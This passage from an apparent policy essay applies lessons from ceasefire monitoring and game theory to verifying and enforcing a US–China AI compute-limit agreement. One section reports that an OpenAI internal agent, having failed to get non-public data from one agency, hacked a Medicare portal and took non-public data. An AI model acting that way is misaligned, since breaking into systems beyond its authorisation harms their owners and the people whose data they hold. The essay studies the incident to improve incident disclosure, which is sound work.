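The OSCE mission classified every shot, burst or explosion as a violation. Its deputy head, Alexander Hug, defended this rule in an interview reported by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2017). He said that the Minsk agreements made no exception for return fire and that it was difficult to determine who had started shooting. The rule let monitors avoid arguments about self-defence, but it treated a soldier who returned fire the same as the attacker.

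In 2019, monitors in South Sudan wrote that they had to separate violence related to the conflict from cattle raids and traditional rivalries. Verjee does not fault them for seeking nuance, but he warns that armed groups can exploit the distinction. A commander who wants to attack a village has a reason to disguise the attack as a cattle raid. Buchanan and colleagues recommend that agreements state unambiguously which conduct they prohibit. This helps, but monitors would still have to determine why a particular raid took place.

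In Sri Lanka the head of mission had final authority to interpret the ceasefire agreement, so a ruling was close to a legal judgement. The mission ruled against the Tamil Tigers several thousand times and against the government several hundred times. The Tigers probably did commit more violations, but the gap also reflects what monitors could prove. Many of the rulings against the Tigers were for recruiting children, whose families could identify the recruiters. When an unknown gunman shot someone and rode away, the mission often could not rule against anybody.

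The OSCE mission's policy on attribution, or finding which party was responsible, was less simple than its critics suggest. Verjee and Sticher fault it for not naming the responsible party. Hug did avoid saying which side had provoked an escalation around the town of Avdiivka, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *OSCE Mission Deputy Chief Monitor Hug Deems Armed Forces, Militants Violating*. Yet as he was leaving the mission in 2018, he said its reports showed "where and by whom" violations took place, according to the news agency UNIAN. As an example, he said that 45% of the heavy weapons monitors had found in forbidden areas that year were in government-held territory and 55% were in separatist-held territory.

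These statements are compatible. If a tank stood in a forbidden area that only one side controlled, its owner was obvious. Monitors could also publish the direction a shell had come from, but they usually withheld a verdict on who had started an exchange of fire.

More verdicts might have made violations more damaging to the party responsible, but the evidence on weapons gives some reason for doubt. Hug said that readers of the reports could see whose weapons they were, "and yet the hardware doesn't move". A formal accusation from the OSCE might have carried more weight than a location in a daily report, but a party that ignored the reports could probably have ignored an accusation too.

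Neutral wording also repeatedly angered people in Ukraine, according to Härtel and colleagues, who describe a dispute over an article in *Foreign Policy*. In 2018 the magazine removed a remark by Hug that the OSCE had seen no direct evidence of Russian involvement in eastern Ukraine, explaining that the remark did not convey his intended view. Readers easily take "we have not seen it" to mean that nothing happened, when it only describes what the observers saw. AI inspectors would face the same problem whenever they reported no evidence of a hidden training run, so they should also state which sites and records they had been able to check.

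### Public reports and private ones

The missions differed most in what they published. The counts below come from Verjee.

| Mission | Known reports | Publication | Treatment of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | At least 91 daily reports, plus others | No daily reports released | Set out mainly in private |
| Sri Lanka, 2002–08 | Rulings on complaints; no count of reports | Totals and some major rulings released | Rulings named the party at fault |
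| South Sudan, 2014–18 | At least 118 | Private at first, public later | Reports often named the party |
| Ukraine, 2014–22 | At least 2,887, including 2,432 daily reports | Public, in three languages | Locations and facts, seldom a verdict on who began the shooting |

Publication lets outsiders check a mission's work and makes it harder for a party to deny a violation, but it can also put people in danger. In January 2017 Hug told journalists in separatist-held Donetsk that he had seen Ukrainian forces setting up new positions near a water filtration station. The website Ukrainska Pravda suggested that his remarks had revealed the positions and perhaps provoked a separatist attack. Härtel and colleagues do not endorse the allegation, which seems to rest mostly on timing, but they note that it hurt the mission's image whether or not it was justified.

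The Kosovo mission's mandate did not provide for publishing its daily reports, but in January 1999 its head, William Walker, publicly blamed Yugoslav forces for killing about 45 people in the village of Račak. The Yugoslav government ordered him to leave the country, then suspended the order. Private reporting therefore did not keep the mission out of a public dispute over a finding this serious.

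Reporting a violation privately is more useful when the party can still correct it. A commander who is told privately that one of his guns is past the agreed line can move it without seeming to give in. If he refuses, the mission can still publish the finding. The order matters because publishing a private accusation is easier than retracting a public one.

### What the parties learn from a report

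Researchers usually treat monitors' reports as a way to give rivals credible information. Verjee draws on archives, the reports themselves and more than 100 interviews to argue that reporting also changes the conflict in three ways.

First, monitors shape the story of a conflict by choosing what to include in their reports and whether to present a killing as an isolated crime or part of a pattern. At the start of January 1999, monitors in Kosovo linked individual murders to wider unease among the population. A day later, they described the situation as calm, although people were still dying. In South Sudan, monitors attributed sexual violence to a lack of military discipline, although other researchers consider it a deliberate method of war. If those researchers are right, commanders are responsible for the violence itself, not just for controlling their men poorly.

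Second, reports make obligations more precise. Yugoslavia had promised the Kosovo mission full freedom of movement, but the text did not mention prisons. After both sides' forces had kept monitors from seeing detainees, the mission asked in January 1999 for access to every detention facility. In February the Kosovo Liberation Army, the main rebel group, let monitors into one of its facilities. In 2018 monitors in South Sudan turned a general duty to provide information into a request for each force's size, GPS coordinates and commander's telephone number. Frequent reporting adds pressure, because monitors must soon report whether they got what they asked for.

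Third, the parties learn what monitors miss or will not say. In January 1999 the Kosovo mission heard of a mass shooting in the village of Rakovina. The government's explanation, a traffic accident, lacked credibility, but the mission did not refute it and did not follow up on the case in its internal reports. In South Sudan, where armed groups widely used child soldiers, monitors first reported on the subject nine months into the war and did not report on it again for almost six months. A commander could reasonably have concluded that monitors either could not detect child soldiers or did not consider them a priority.

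Verjee's clearest example comes from Wunaliet, a site in South Sudan where fighters were supposed to assemble. In October 2022 the forces there turned monitors away. The monitors' report disclosed that their previous visit had been 20 months earlier and that a letter of complaint had gone unanswered. It recorded no consequence for the refusal. The commander at Wunaliet already knew this, but other commanders could now see how rarely monitors came and how little happened to someone who kept them out.

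Keeping such a report from the public would not solve the problem if the parties still received it. But leaving out the 20-month gap would have hidden a serious failing from the governments that paid for the mission.

Verjee's evidence shows that reports create opportunities for violations, but not how often parties take them. He chose Kosovo and South Sudan because the missions were so different, which makes it more likely that the same processes occur elsewhere but doesn't show how often. He also doesn't show that another commander read the Wunaliet report and shut out monitors because of it. He doesn't claim that monitoring does more harm than good, and he accepts that monitored ceasefires generally last longer.

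### Why one alarm is not enough

Inspectors of an AI agreement would also have to decide how much evidence to require before accusing anyone. The answer depends partly on how common violations are. Suppose inspectors screen 2,000 data centres, 5% of which are in breach of a compute limit, using a check that flags 90% of the sites in breach and 10% of the compliant ones.

| Result | Sites in breach | Honest sites | Share in breach |
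|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Flagged, then flagged again | 81 | 19 | 81% |
| Flagged, then cleared | 9 | 171 | 5% |

The check catches nine breaches in ten, but only about 32% of flagged sites are in breach. Compliant sites are so much more common that the small share of them flagged by mistake makes up most of the flags. An inspectorate that published every flag as a violation would be wrong about two times in three.

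If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the site, the chance of a breach rises to 81%. If the second check clears the site, the chance falls back to the original 5%. Requiring two flags cuts the number of false accusations from 190 to 19, but it also raises the number of missed breaches from 10 to 19.

The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Suppose that half of the 190 false alarms come from an error in the chip register and that the second check relies on the same register. The second check will repeat those 95 mistakes and also flag about ten of the other 95 honest sites. Only 44% of the sites flagged twice would then be in breach.

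Attribution adds another uncertainty. If a site is 81% likely to be in breach, and any breach there is 60% likely to have been ordered by the government rather than committed by a company on its own, the chance that the government ordered a breach is only 49%. Inspectors should therefore state separately how sure they are that a breach occurred and who was responsible.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

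A 2026 incident shows how poorly a warning can be passed on even when the sender admits what happened. In June an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

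| Period in 2026 | Days | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | In OpenAI's logs; its security team had documented the breach by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | With OpenAI, which was still investigating |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | With the agency that runs Medicare, until it reached the prime minister's office |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collected security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

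Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that the company had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI waited for much the same reason that monitors seek corroboration. But the owner of an exposed server needs to hear about a likely break-in before every detail is clear.

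The Australian government was responsible for only nine of the 92 days, but a nine-day delay would be serious if the two governments were nuclear powers and an agent had entered a military system.

### Accident reports and allegations

The Medicare case was an accident, and no treaty governed it. An accident report comes from the side whose system caused the trouble, which has most of the facts and some reason to delay reporting them or play them down. An allegation of a treaty violation comes from an inspectorate or from a rival government, which may have few facts and a reason to exaggerate them.

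The alert channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 seems to be meant for accidents. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure. EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, public statements did not explain what would happen after an alert.

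Washington and Moscow kept the two kinds of message apart during the Cold War. Under a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A separate body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with questions about compliance with arms treaties and met in private. A similar division for AI might look like this:

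| | Accident report | Allegation of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | The government where the developer is based | Either government, or the inspectorate |
| What it contains | Time, systems affected, whether the danger continues, what the other side should do | The rule in question, the site, the evidence and how certain the accuser is |
| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours of discovery; fuller account within 30 days | Reply within 14 days; access to the site sooner if evidence could disappear |
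| Standard of evidence | Reasonable suspicion | One credible indication to ask a question; independent corroboration for a finding |
| First recipient | Duty officers of every affected government | The joint commission |

This proposal rests on an analogy, and negotiators might well choose other deadlines. The main reason for the division is that a mistaken accident warning wastes some people's evening, while a mistaken allegation could lead a government to abandon the agreement. In the screening example, a 32% chance of a breach would justify a confidential question and perhaps a visit, but not a public finding.

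A government will hesitate to report an accident if its rival can treat the report as a confession. But if reporting brought immunity, a government caught running a forbidden project could call it an accident. Negotiators could address both problems by agreeing that a report is not itself an admission, but that inspectors may still investigate the events it describes.

Companies should report to their own government, which would pass serious cases on through the channel. Letting them accuse foreign competitors directly would invite abuse. An employee who suspected a hidden project could report it to the inspectorate. The channel would also need to reach third countries, since Australia would not have learned anything about Medicare through a channel between only the United States and China.

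**Deadlines.** A 24-hour rule would have required OpenAI to first notify Australia by 13 August, four weeks before the email. That would still have been 55 days after the breach, because the 24 hours would have started only when OpenAI noticed it. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a developer some reason not to look hard for breaches. It would work better alongside a duty to review the logs of agents with internet access within, say, a week. The receiving office should have to acknowledge each notice within an hour, and the sender should telephone if it doesn't.

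Some details should stay private for a while. If a notice describes a hole in a government server, publishing it before engineers have closed the hole would help other attackers. Inspectors would also have to protect trade secrets and the names of informants. Information Age reports that Australian officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Agreeing on a publication date in the first notice would address that concern.

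The Wunaliet report suggests that an inspectorate should also consider what its reports reveal about its own habits. If inspectors visit sites in a fixed rotation, a company that learns the date of the last visit can estimate the date of the next. If every site has the same 10% chance of a visit each month, regardless of when the last one took place, knowing that date doesn't help the company predict the next visit. The inspectorate could then publish its record of visits and refusals without revealing much about future inspections.

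The accused government should not be able to block publication of formal findings, even if the joint commission works by consensus. The inspectorate could have the right to publish a short conclusion after 60 days, alongside the government's reply, while the detailed evidence stayed with the commission.

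## Graduated responses to violations

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what should happen after one country catches another breaking an arms control agreement. Roberts still called this the fundamental question about compliance in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). Iklé had already argued in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that put that country back where it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

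Iklé was asking about *L*, the loss that follows detection in the simple model of compliance. A larger *L* deters more cheating but does more damage when the accusation is wrong. A graduated response, which becomes more severe as violations grow more serious or are repeated, is meant to deter cheating while limiting the damage from wrong accusations.

### What ceasefire parties do about violations

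The mildest response to a ceasefire violation is a telephone call. For example, a commander who sees a tank past the agreed line can call his counterpart and ask him to move it. If that fails, a joint commission can investigate and agree on a correction, such as withdrawing the tank or disciplining an officer. Monitors or governments can publicly blame the violator, donors can withhold aid, and other states can impose sanctions. The injured party can also resume fighting, in one place or everywhere. Parties often skip steps, and they don't start with a telephone call when the violation is a full offensive.

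Several of these responses were formally available in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian and Russian officers worked together in the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination, which grew from 45 members to 128, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's pullout from ceasefire monitoring team* (2017). The centre negotiated local truces so that crews could repair infrastructure and both sides could collect their dead and wounded. The separatist authorities, whose fighters held one side of the line, never had seats in it.

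Larger corrections stalled. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, reports that the parties failed to carry out a September 2016 decision to pull their forces apart, starting in three places. In December 2017, 75 Russian officers left the centre, which UCMC's *Withdrawal syndrome* describes as a unique channel between the two militaries. The OSCE counted about 980 explosions in the Donetsk region around then, up from about 650 in the previous reporting period, but one short-term rise doesn't show that the departure caused it.

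The Ukrainian officers carried on alone and said they sent the OSCE mission 109 protest notes about gross violations without getting the response they wanted from the other side (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's JCCC sends protest note on Russia-occupation forces shelling in Donbas*). The mission documented more than 1.5 million violations between 2016 and 2021, according to GPPi's *Presence without Power*.

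Practitioners disagree about how far monitoring should lead to punishment. Some of those Buchanan and colleagues consulted argued that reports change behaviour only if violations have political, economic or reputational consequences. Others thought that punishment makes parties defensive and less committed. Both groups could be right about different violations, since a planned attack warrants punishment but a stray patrol should be handled by talking to the party responsible.

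### Mindanao's joint committees

The Philippine government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group in Mindanao, signed a ceasefire in 1997. Each side set up a coordinating committee, and the two committees worked together as a joint commission. According to *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025), the committees could deal directly with local commanders instead of waiting for orders from Manila. The army put generals in charge of the government's committee so that colonels in the field would listen to it.

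At first, local civic groups investigated violations. They couldn't always reach the scene, and the army accused them of favouring the MILF. In 1998 a team that also included representatives of both parties took over. Its members could try to stop a clash before anyone had written a report. Monitors led by Malaysia joined in 2004.

In 2011, Philippine soldiers hunting another armed group on the island of Basilan entered MILF areas, and MILF fighters joined the battle against the soldiers, several of whom died. The ceasefire committees investigated with a civic monitoring group and found violations on both sides. The colonel in charge had not coordinated the operation with the ceasefire committee, as the rules required. The president had him court-martialled, the MILF punished its own local commander, and peace talks continued despite public anger. Each side probably found it easier to discipline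 its own commander than to accept a penalty from the other.

The government's committee counted 218 armed skirmishes with the MILF in 2008, 115 in 2009, 14 in 2010, 8 in 2011 and none in the next three years. These figures come from only one party. The joint commission probably helped reduce the fighting, but progress in the talks also gave both sides more reason to hold back, and nobody can separate the two effects.

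It could not restrain leaders who had chosen to fight. The government's committee stopped functioning in 2000, when the president ordered the army to capture every MILF camp. The ceasefire broke down again in 2003 and 2008.

Good procedures also failed when people ignored them. Under PA-X's *Implementing Guidelines on the Joint Communiqué of 6 May 2002*, a liaison group had to give both committees 24 hours' notice of police or army operations, except against listed high-priority targets. In January 2015 police raided Mamasapano to catch a wanted bomb-maker without coordinating with the committees or the liaison group. The fighting killed 44 police officers, 17 MILF members and at least five civilians before the committees could stop it. The ceasefire survived, but the outcry stalled the law meant to carry out the peace agreement.

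### Darfur's Ceasefire Commission

Sudan's government and two rebel movements agreed to a ceasefire in Darfur in April 2004. The agreement provided for a commission of all three parties, chaired by the African Union, with the European Union as deputy chair and the UN and the United States as observers. This was a stronger outside presence than Mindanao had at the start, yet both sides kept violating the ceasefire.

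Part of the trouble was that the agreement had no maps, so observers could not tell whether a unit was in the wrong place. The parties had not even agreed to the same text. Clayton and colleagues describe how a mediator added a handwritten clause requiring the rebels to assemble at identified sites. The government signed that version, but the rebels had never approved the clause. The government then argued that it had to neutralise its allied militias only if the rebels assembled first. A commission could hardly order a correction when the parties disagreed about what they had promised.

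The parties also had little wish to stop. The rebels had signed to gain time to move the fighting elsewhere, and the government saw a chance to confine them to the mountains and desert. In August 2006, at Washington's request, the commission excluded the movements that had refused to sign a new peace agreement. These movements were still fighting, so the commission lost contact with the groups whose conduct it most needed to discuss.

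An AI commission could avoid some of the mistakes made in Darfur if the United States and China agreed, before the limit took effect, on one text in both languages, a common list of sites and one method of counting computation. These steps would help little if either government had signed only to gain time.

### Choosing a proportionate answer

Almost all ceasefires are violated (Sticher 2022, *Ceasefire Violations*), so parties must often decide whether to retaliate. *Deciding on the Tit for the Tat* (Wiehler 2021) argues that they look for a response that protects their interests in the conflict without destroying an agreement they still want. Limited violence can help preserve a ceasefire, because a party that never responds invites further attacks, while a well-chosen response can let both sides return to compliance. The two Mindanao ceasefires Wiehler studies show how this can work but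 not how often it does.

The parties may disagree about which attack was the violation and which the response. After the Basilan clash, the MILF described attacks in two other towns as retaliation for earlier military raids, according to Inquirer's *The fragile peace*. The MILF's spokesman admitted that the fighters had not coordinated with its central command. The army could easily have seen these attacks as a new offensive.

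Small errors of judgement can also compound. If each side overestimates the severity of the other's last action by 20% and responds in proportion, the tenth response will be about six times as severe as the original violation.

### A repeated game with false alarms

A simple repeated game shows why the severity of a response matters when information is poor. It resembles a model that the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984 to explain why cartel members sometimes start price wars. Suppose two governments keep an AI restraint agreement over many periods, such as months. Each earns 1 in each period when both comply.

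- *g* is the one-time gain from cheating in a single period.
- *d* is the chance that a breach sets off an alarm.
- *e* is the chance of a false alarm when both governments comply.
- *D*, the discount factor, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *T* is the number of periods for which an alarm suspends cooperation. Each government earns 0 in those periods.
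- *V* is the present value of the agreement to a government that complies, while the agreement is in force.

A government that complies earns 1 now. With probability 1 − *e* there is no alarm, and the agreement is still in force next period. With probability *e* there is a false alarm, and the government must wait *T* extra periods. Therefore *V* = 1 + *D*(1 − *e*)*V* + *eD*^(*T*+1)*V*, which rearranges to:

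*V* = 1 / (1 − *D*(1 − *e*) − *eD*^(*T*+1))

Cheating adds *g* now but raises the chance of an alarm from *e* to *d*. An alarm costs the government *D*(1 − *D*^*T*)*V*, because it delays the rest of the agreement by *T* periods. Cheating does not pay if:

*g* ≤ *D*(*d* − *e*)(1 − *D*^*T*)*V*

The table uses *D* = 0.95, *d* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.05. The last two columns include an inspection between the alarm and the suspension. The inspection confirms 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms, which lowers *d* to 0.54 and *e* to 0.01.

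| Length of suspension | Largest gain deterred | Value of agreement | Largest gain deterred, with inspection | Value of agreement, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 | 19.8 |
| 5 periods | 1.9 | 16.5 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 20 periods | 4.2 | 12.4 | 5.8 | 17.8 |
| Permanent | 5.4 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 |

Without inspections, lengthening the suspension of cooperation from one period to 20 deters violations that would gain a government about eight times as much, but the agreement loses about a third of its value. False alarms occur on average once every 20 periods of cooperation, so if each one suspends cooperation for another 20 periods, two honest governments will spend half their time without an agreement.

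Inspecting before suspending makes long suspensions much less wasteful. A 20-period suspension with an inspection deters more cheating than a five-period suspension without one, and leaves the agreement worth more. These figures don't include the cost of the inspection or the time it takes.

Governments could also save severe penalties for repeated alarms. Suppose a long suspension requires three alarms within ten periods. At the original error rates, an honest government has about a 1% chance of reaching three, while one that cheats in every period has about a 99% chance. This rule works badly against a government that needs to cheat only once.

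The model depends on both governments carrying out the suspension. If the threat works perfectly, nobody cheats and every alarm is false, so each government will be tempted to ignore the next one. Once they routinely ignore alarms, the threat no longer deters cheating.

### Graduated sanctions in local commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many communities that had managed shared irrigation systems, forests and pastures for generations. People watched each other and usually gave a first offender only a small fine. Penalties rose for more serious or repeated offences, and some Japanese villages could eventually banish an offender. A small fine reminds a farmer who took water out of turn in a drought that the neighbours are watching, whereas a ruinous fine might turn the farmer against the rules.

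Ostrom drew this principle from comparing long-lasting arrangements with fragile and failed ones. The comparison doesn't prove that mild penalties made the arrangements last, because communities that already cooperated well may have found such penalties easier to adopt. The same problem arises with ceasefires.

Part of the lesson applies to rival states, which also make honest mistakes, face each other repeatedly and resent punishments that seem excessive. But in a village many members can punish one, whereas the United States and China would each have to punish an equal that they can't banish. A state that trains a powerful AI system in secret might also become harder to punish afterwards, while a herder who grazes three extra cows doesn't become strong enough to ignore the village.

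### A response sequence for a compute limit

No AI restraint agreement has tested a response sequence. The one below combines the ceasefire examples with the logic of the repeated game.

| Step | When to use it | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One credible sign of a breach | The joint commission asks a confidential question | A reply by the agreed deadline |
| Explanation | After every query | The accused government provides records and names people who can answer questions | The commission accepts the account or orders an inspection |
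| Special inspection | The account is missing or conflicts with the evidence | Inspectors visit, and disputed computing work stops while they are there | A finding that states how certain the inspectors are |
| Correction | The inspectors confirm a breach and the government cooperates | The government registers or removes chips and gives up computing time | Inspectors confirm the correction |
| Matched suspension | The government blocks inspectors, refuses a correction or repeats the breach | The other government suspends a comparable duty | A fixed end date, or earlier correction |
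| Trade or chip restrictions | The breach is deliberate and serious, or suspension has failed | The other government applies restrictions from a list agreed in advance | The violator meets published conditions |
| Withdrawal | The breach defeats the purpose of the agreement | The injured government gives notice and leaves | A new agreement |

Suppose the 3,000 undeclared chips in the earlier warehouse example are H100s, and a university says it misread the rules. A special inspection shows that the chips ran for 60 days, or 4.3 million chip-hours, which is about 6% of what a training run of 10²⁶ calculations needs. As a correction, the university's government could register the chips and switch off 10,000 permitted ones for 18 days, which gives up the same amount of computing time. If that government refused to let inspectors in, the other government could move to a matched suspension.

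The sequence of responses needs agreed triggers, or officials will argue about each step while the breach continues. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes similar triggers for dangerous capabilities. The two governments would agree on early warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which development steps to slow or stop if they appeared. These triggers would apply even if nobody had cheated, so negotiators would need to keep such a pause separate from any penalty.

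**Matched suspension** is easy to reverse, but if the injured government responds by resuming its own training, it adds to the danger that the agreement was supposed to reduce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a pause in advanced AI development. A government that discovers a rival's secret work in time can resume its own work or keep waiting. In Gan's example, resuming is worth 1.0 to that government and waiting 0.6, so its threat to resume is believable.

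In Gan's illustrative numbers, a government that resumes development recovers strategic influence worth 1.2. It loses 0.6 to extra development costs and 0.2 to the added risk that a catastrophe destroys the other things it values. If it valued those things more than three times as highly, it would do better to keep waiting, and its threat to resume would not be credible. A government that greatly fears advanced AI may therefore struggle to convince a rival that it would respond to a breach by building more of it.

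The injured government could suspend a less dangerous duty instead. For example, it could buy chips above its quota and leave them switched off under the inspectors' seals. The purchase would show resolve and could be reversed, though the spare chips would speed up a later race.

### Throttling trade

Trade restrictions can penalize a violator without anyone training a more powerful system. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept limits on the pace of AI that leave it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to push for a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. A government could later throttle trade as a penalty for breaking the deal.

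The proposal has an advantage over resuming training, because a government can adjust the size of trade restrictions and can lift them. But research on ceasefires signed under diplomatic or economic pressure suggests that threatening a party into signing an agreement does not ensure that it will keep complying.

China can also retaliate. The trade truce of October 2025 paused a severe Chinese licensing system for rare earths, magnets and related technology, according to CFR's *Media Briefing Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*. Inside Retail's *Inside China's expanding economic toolkit targeting the US* lists steps China took during the truce to prepare for further disputes: laws to punish foreign entities that move supply chains out of China, tighter licensing of rare earths and a ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres. The chip ban weakens any American threat to withhold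 chips.

In 2025 the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). It had already detected the conduct and had penalties available. Governments could be just as reluctant to penalize a small breach of a compute limit.

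Linking AI to trade could also make an agreement harder to reach. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that safety talks should stay separate from economic competition, and cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. A threat to cut trade unless China signs would seem to confirm that suspicion.

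A penalty also works poorly if the other side doubts that compliance will end it. Sudan's leaders expected the United States to lift sanctions after they signed a peace agreement with southern rebels in 2005. The United States kept the sanctions because of Darfur, and Clayton and colleagues report that Sudan's leaders then placed little value on Western promises. Threats had also lost force by 2006, when a senior Sudanese official said the UN Security Council had "threatened us so many times, we no longer take it seriously".

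A government can withhold chip exports in response to a violation only if it would otherwise allow them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes Washington's choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. Strict controls may slow China's AI development, but they leave Washington fewer chips to offer for compliance or withhold after a breach.

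Trade restrictions therefore look more useful as a late penalty than as a way to force China into an agreement. Both governments would need the right to impose them, but only after a formal finding of a violation. Unrelated demands would be harder to add if the agreement listed in advance which goods could be restricted and the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a much harsher threat. It argues that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, first covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and if necessary by physically attacking its facilities. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that fear of sabotage could discourage each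 state from racing ahead, even without a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which a threat of force leads to an agreement. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. In return, China might get access to older models or a share of the economic gains. Fear of war could plausibly produce such an agreement, but an agreement that mostly restricts one side would give that side a strong reason to escape it once the danger had passed.

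Sabotage would also make inspection harder. Verifying a compute limit would require governments to disclose where their large data centres are, which would help a rival choose targets. A government that expected attacks would have reason to hide or disperse its chips. Training runs also fail because of faulty hardware and software, so a developer might blame a rival for an ordinary breakdown.

A mistaken response could do great harm. Governments can reschedule an inspection visit that was suspended over a false alarm, but if the false alarm leads to an attack on a building that also runs hospital and banking software, an apology may not prevent retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a related point about preventive war, arguing that fighting a peer or near-peer competitor would probably cause the United States extremely heavy losses.

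These drawbacks make the threat of sabotage least believable against small breaches, which would be the most common kind under a compute limit. Nobody would expect a war over 3,000 chips in a warehouse. The possibility of sabotage may still deter an open race for dominance, but negotiators should keep it out of the response sequence. They could also promise not to interfere with declared data centres while inspectors have access.

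### When one breach could be decisive

A gradual sequence could be far too weak if a single breach gave a state a lasting lead. In the repeated game, even a permanent suspension deters a breach only if the gain from it is no more than 5.4 without inspections, or 8.5 with them. The game also assumes that the agreement is worth as much after a suspension as before, but a state with a decisive lead might have no reason to return to the old terms.

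Gan's model describes this danger better because one secret advance can settle the contest. In the model, each government gets 2.5 from cooperation, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered. A government caught cheating ends up in the open race, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. If an unanswered advance were worth 10, the required chance would be 83%.

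If a rival cheated despite deterrence at the 32% level, 68% of its secret advances would still succeed. In Gan's example, cutting that share to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either government would be willing to pay for. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the weaker follower in Gan's main example. Gan's game has no false alarms, so the real difficulties could be greater.

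The agreement could let governments skip steps and go straight to suspension for certain breaches, such as a large undeclared training run or a refusal to let inspectors into a large cluster that is already running. Inspectors could also freeze disputed work before anyone decides on guilt. Stopping 10,000 chips for five days would cost about $2.4 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The agreement could compensate the owner if the suspicion proved wrong, which makes an early freeze easier to justify than an early punishment.

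Neither measure helps if a state can gain a decisive lead before anyone detects the breach, and a harsher penalty afterward doesn't help much. The two governments would have to set the compute limit well below the level they considered dangerous, so that they had time to respond to a first breach. A wider margin would also forbid more harmless and useful work, and developers in both countries would press their governments to narrow it.

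## Small violations that add up: salami tactics

A compute limit set well below the danger level leaves time to respond to one large breach, but a patient government could use up the margin in small steps. Salami tactics are a series of breaches that are each too small to provoke a strong response but together change the situation. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader in the late 1940s. He claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

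### Why each slice goes unanswered

The best-known account of salami tactics is by the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He was sure that a child had invented them. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, wades about and goes a little deeper. Each time, his parents have to decide whether this differs from what they have just allowed, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

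Schelling argued that every commitment has a threshold, usually an unclear one, below which violations bring no response. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across its border. A rival can exploit this by sending a convoy down a forbidden road. If guards stop the convoy, the rival calls it a mistake. If nobody objects, it sends another and begins to treat the road as its own. One of Schelling's examples is a truce in which small violations keep growing but no single one brings a response.

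Suppose the victim loses 1 unit with each step and would lose 5 in a confrontation. If it weighs only the latest step, it will let every one pass and will have lost 12 units after twelve steps. Confronting the rival would have been worthwhile by the sixth step if doing so recovered all the losses so far, or at the first step if doing so prevented the rest. The tactic therefore works best when each accepted step becomes the new starting point, so the victim can contest only the next one.

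Salami tactics can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident meant to stay below the threshold for an American response. He suggested that a government with a reputation for sometimes overreacting to small things may tempt its rivals less.

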